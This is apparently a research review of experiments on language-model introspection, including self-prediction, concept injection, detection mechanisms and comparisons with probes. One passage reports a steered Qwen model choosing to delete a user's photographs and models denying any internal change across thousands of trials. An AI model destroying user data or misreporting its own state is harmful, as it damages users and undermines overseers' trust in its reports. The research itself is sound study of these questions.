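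This suggests privileged access but doesn't require a self-model. A model asked what the second word of its answer would be could start computing the answer as usual and report that word, which would work less well for another model because it would compute a different answer. Singh and colleagues report that Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Song and colleagues argue that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. They found no further advantage when models predicted themselves.

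Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had the advantage.

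In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without fine-tuning them for the task or letting them reason in writing.

| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own answer | 38–60% |
| Predict its choice in an ethical dilemma after reasoning | 54–70% |
| Identify which of five similar questions led to one of its answers | 36–61% |
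| Guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself | 91–99% |

On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). But the other models had no examples of the target's behaviour to learn from, so this comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues'.

When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose in the dilemmas after reasoning, its predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. Asking for a prediction may just make the model read the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to a reasoned one. The request made Qwen3-32B spread its attention more evenly over the dilemma in one late layer, and copying this attention pattern into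 an ordinary run produced 23.9% of the change that the request caused in its answer.

### Describing learned habits

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. As Lindsey describes, the models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to lotteries. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights for the features of each option. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices.

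The agent in the earlier example, which always turns back at cell 3, can have that habit without representing it. An accurate description of a habit is better evidence of such a representation than the habit alone, but training may have changed the behaviour and the description separately. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with randomly assigned words, and it then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" The improvement may only mean that training had made the assigned word more likely whenever the prompt appeared.

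Similarly, training on risky choices could make words about risk more likely. Lindsey cites a version of the experiment in which a single steering vector produced the risky habit, and takes the model's ability to still describe the habit as a sign of introspection. But a single vector could promote both risky choices and the word "risk". Even accurate reports of learned weights could come from stored facts rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Singh and colleagues say that Plunkett and colleagues recognise this possibility.

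Models' self-descriptions seem less informative about habits that were not trained deliberately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether such descriptions predict a model's behaviour in other contexts, using other models' behaviour as a baseline. It concludes that the descriptions are largely generic, and it found no improvement in more capable models.

### Tests that avoid self-report

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use with animals, which cannot describe their thoughts. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or delegate it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is for the pair to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should delegate the questions it would probably get wrong.

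Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's answers to the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for features such as topic, length and human-rated difficulty. The correlation between answering a question correctly in the earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3 for any model on any question set. Using the model's uncertainty in the earlier test instead of its correctness raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

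Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether it will succeed, and these results suggest that some models also use this information. But the evidence is correlational, and signs that a question would be hard for anyone often predicted the decisions at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a multiple-choice or short-answer question again, without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To change its answer on purpose, it has to work out what it said before. Some answers change merely because the prompt is different, so a control prompt explains that the answer was lost. The score is

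(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the share of answers that change in the game and c₀ the share that change after the control prompt. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced results on both multiple-choice sets that random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could not explain. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on these experiments, GPT-4o switched to its original second choice in 73% of changed answers to factual questions, where random choice among the other three options would give 33%.

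A model could do this by ruling out the most plausible option, regardless of who had chosen it. Telling the model that someone else had given the wrong answer would show whether it treats its own answers differently.

### Injecting a concept

In concept injection, researchers set the internal state themselves, so they know what a correct report would be. Lindsey's main experiment works as follows:

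1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread". Subtract the average for the same request about other words, which leaves a vector v for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and that they will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer.
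4. Ask the same question on control trials without an injection.

Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspection:

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is correct | The model has to name the injected concept |
| Grounding | The report would change if the state changed | Only the injection differs between trials |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own output | The model has to report the injection before it mentions the concept |
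| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state | Only indirect evidence |

The last criterion excludes a model that writes "I am thinking about bread" only because the injection makes "bread" a likely word. Asking the model whether there is an injected thought helps rule this out, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the answer "yes". But Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

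At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Production models had no false positives in 100 control trials. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that in small open models, injection also pushed the model towards "yes" on questions such as whether the moon is made of green cheese.

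Other researchers have repeated the experiment with larger open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500. For the first two models, the table below gives the highest rate at any layer, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False positives |
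|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same Gemma model without its "refusal direction" | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The refusal direction makes models decline requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, and the last row supports this.

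Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found another sign of suppression. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking the model about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they applied the final output step to late intermediate layers, "yes" was far more likely after an injection, but the last two or three layers weakened this signal. Giving the model a document that explained how introspection might work raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

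### Does the model detect what was injected?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. If a model could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should tend to be related to that concept. But "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

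They then replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept's name. This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but the detection rate by at most 11.4. Their explanation is that a model first detects an anomaly and then names whichever concept the injection, or the word in the conversation, has made most likely.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often tell from a late layer which of nine concepts they had injected into the model, even though they had stopped injecting it before asking the question. With the best prompt, the answer read from that layer was right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. So some information about the concept survives after the injection ends. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may only have made the model more likely to produce the concept's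 name, without the model recognising anything.

Qwen's detection of injected thoughts is also only partly specific. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one setting where it reported injections in itself more often, it still said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. At the selected settings, Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it made any of these false claims, so a general tendency to accept strange suggestions explains only part of the result.

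### Irregularity or the model's own state?

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, but argue that a model may detect only that something is irregular. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified manipulation through the prompt as injection when the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection". Given a third option for prompt manipulation, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues compare a detector of this kind to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program's report would be accurate and would depend on the activations, but the program would have no representation of itself.

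Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected vectors. They broke the MLPs' computations down into features with a method related to sparse autoencoders, and found two groups. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing is injected. Earlier "evidence carrier" features respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of these carriers, and each contributes a little.

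Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from an injected run into a normal one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers had already written that the model detected a thought, the reset lowered naming from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

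A general push towards "yes" cannot explain these results. Suppose that the model read the injection along a single direction w. For two concept vectors a and b,

w·(a − b) = −w·(b − a)

so if a − b pushed the model towards "yes", b − a would push it towards "no". Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both. A program that measured only the size of the activations would detect both too, but size can't be the whole explanation either. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors before the model noticed any of them.

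In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into one of ten tokens, or none, and asked models where the injection had occurred. They scored only the first token of the answer. Three models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These figures overstate performance on concepts in general because the researchers selected concepts that the models located well.

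A group of 32 attention heads influences whether a model reports a position, and one or two later heads help select which one. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different candidate position, the models most often reported that position. The models rarely reported a position where the concept's name appeared as ordinary text, which suggests that unusual content alone isn't enough to prompt a report.

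Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't simply translate that change into words. By this definition, the evidence for introspection is good. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent something about its own representation, which neither mechanism establishes. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found the gates, also failed the test with three options. Measuring whether a gaslight prompt suppresses the same gates would show whether the gates respond to any kind of irregularity.

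### Training models to detect injections

Post-training appears to create the ability to detect injected thoughts, at least for yes-or-no questions. Macar and colleagues found that in OLMo-3.1-32B, the false positive rate exceeded the correct detection rate by 11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning. After preference training, the correct detection rate was 9.8 points higher than the false positive rate, though neither stage of training was about injected thoughts.

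Training specifically for the task has much larger effects. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. For concepts not used in training, the vector raised the rate at which Gemma detected an injected concept by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which it both detected and correctly named the concept by 54.7 points, without adding false positives. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts that were not in its training examples.

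Macar and colleagues summarise work by Rivera and Africa (2026), who trained a model that reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts, with no false positives. The training also made the model less likely to refuse requests. Ferrara (2026) reports in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* that the skill transferred only to concepts whose vectors were close to those used in training. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise a set of similar directions rather than to inspect its activations in general.

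### Comparing reports with probes

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's self-reports with a linear probe on the same task. They had OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. They trained the probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the last token before the answer. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the base model's training, the model was nearly as accurate as the probe, at 89.6% compared with 99.1%.

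The base model could therefore locate an injection without post-training, although base models fail when asked whether there was one. To locate an injection, the model only has to choose a sentence, so it doesn't need to overcome a habit of saying "yes" or "no". But its accuracy was only 37.7% when the researchers made the injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

The same probe reached 37.2% on the network before any training, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. Attention had carried traces of the injection to later tokens even though the weights were random. An untrained network cannot have learned a self-model, so a readable trace of an internal event isn't evidence of a self-model.

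In other experiments, models' self-reports remain less accurate than probes. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether something had altered their computation. Their answers ranked an altered run above an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, where 50% is chance. Linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. One model always gave the same answer but expressed less confidence in it after an intervention, so some information about the intervention did reach its output.

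Ferrara's later study used a direction that other researchers had identified with pain. When this direction was active, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs instead of switching on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% for a sadness direction. The model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Across the models tested, probes distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

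The label "pain" may be wrong. When models completed "I feel" with this direction applied, they wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A model might therefore have been right not to call the state pain. But a wrong label can't explain why Qwen, before an adapter removed its trained denials of feeling, also said in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

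After further training, the 7B and 8B models in this study reported the pain direction correctly on every new task. The training adjusted a small set of added weights until the models gave the right answers, much as one fits a probe. The result shows that the information was available, but not that the models represented their own states before the training.

Researchers could use the Delegate Game to combine the two methods without injecting an artificial thought. They could probe for the model's confidence in its answer, then edit that state while leaving the answer unchanged. If the model has a self-model that includes its confidence, lowering that confidence should make it report less confidence and delegate more questions, without changing its estimate of how well someone else would do.
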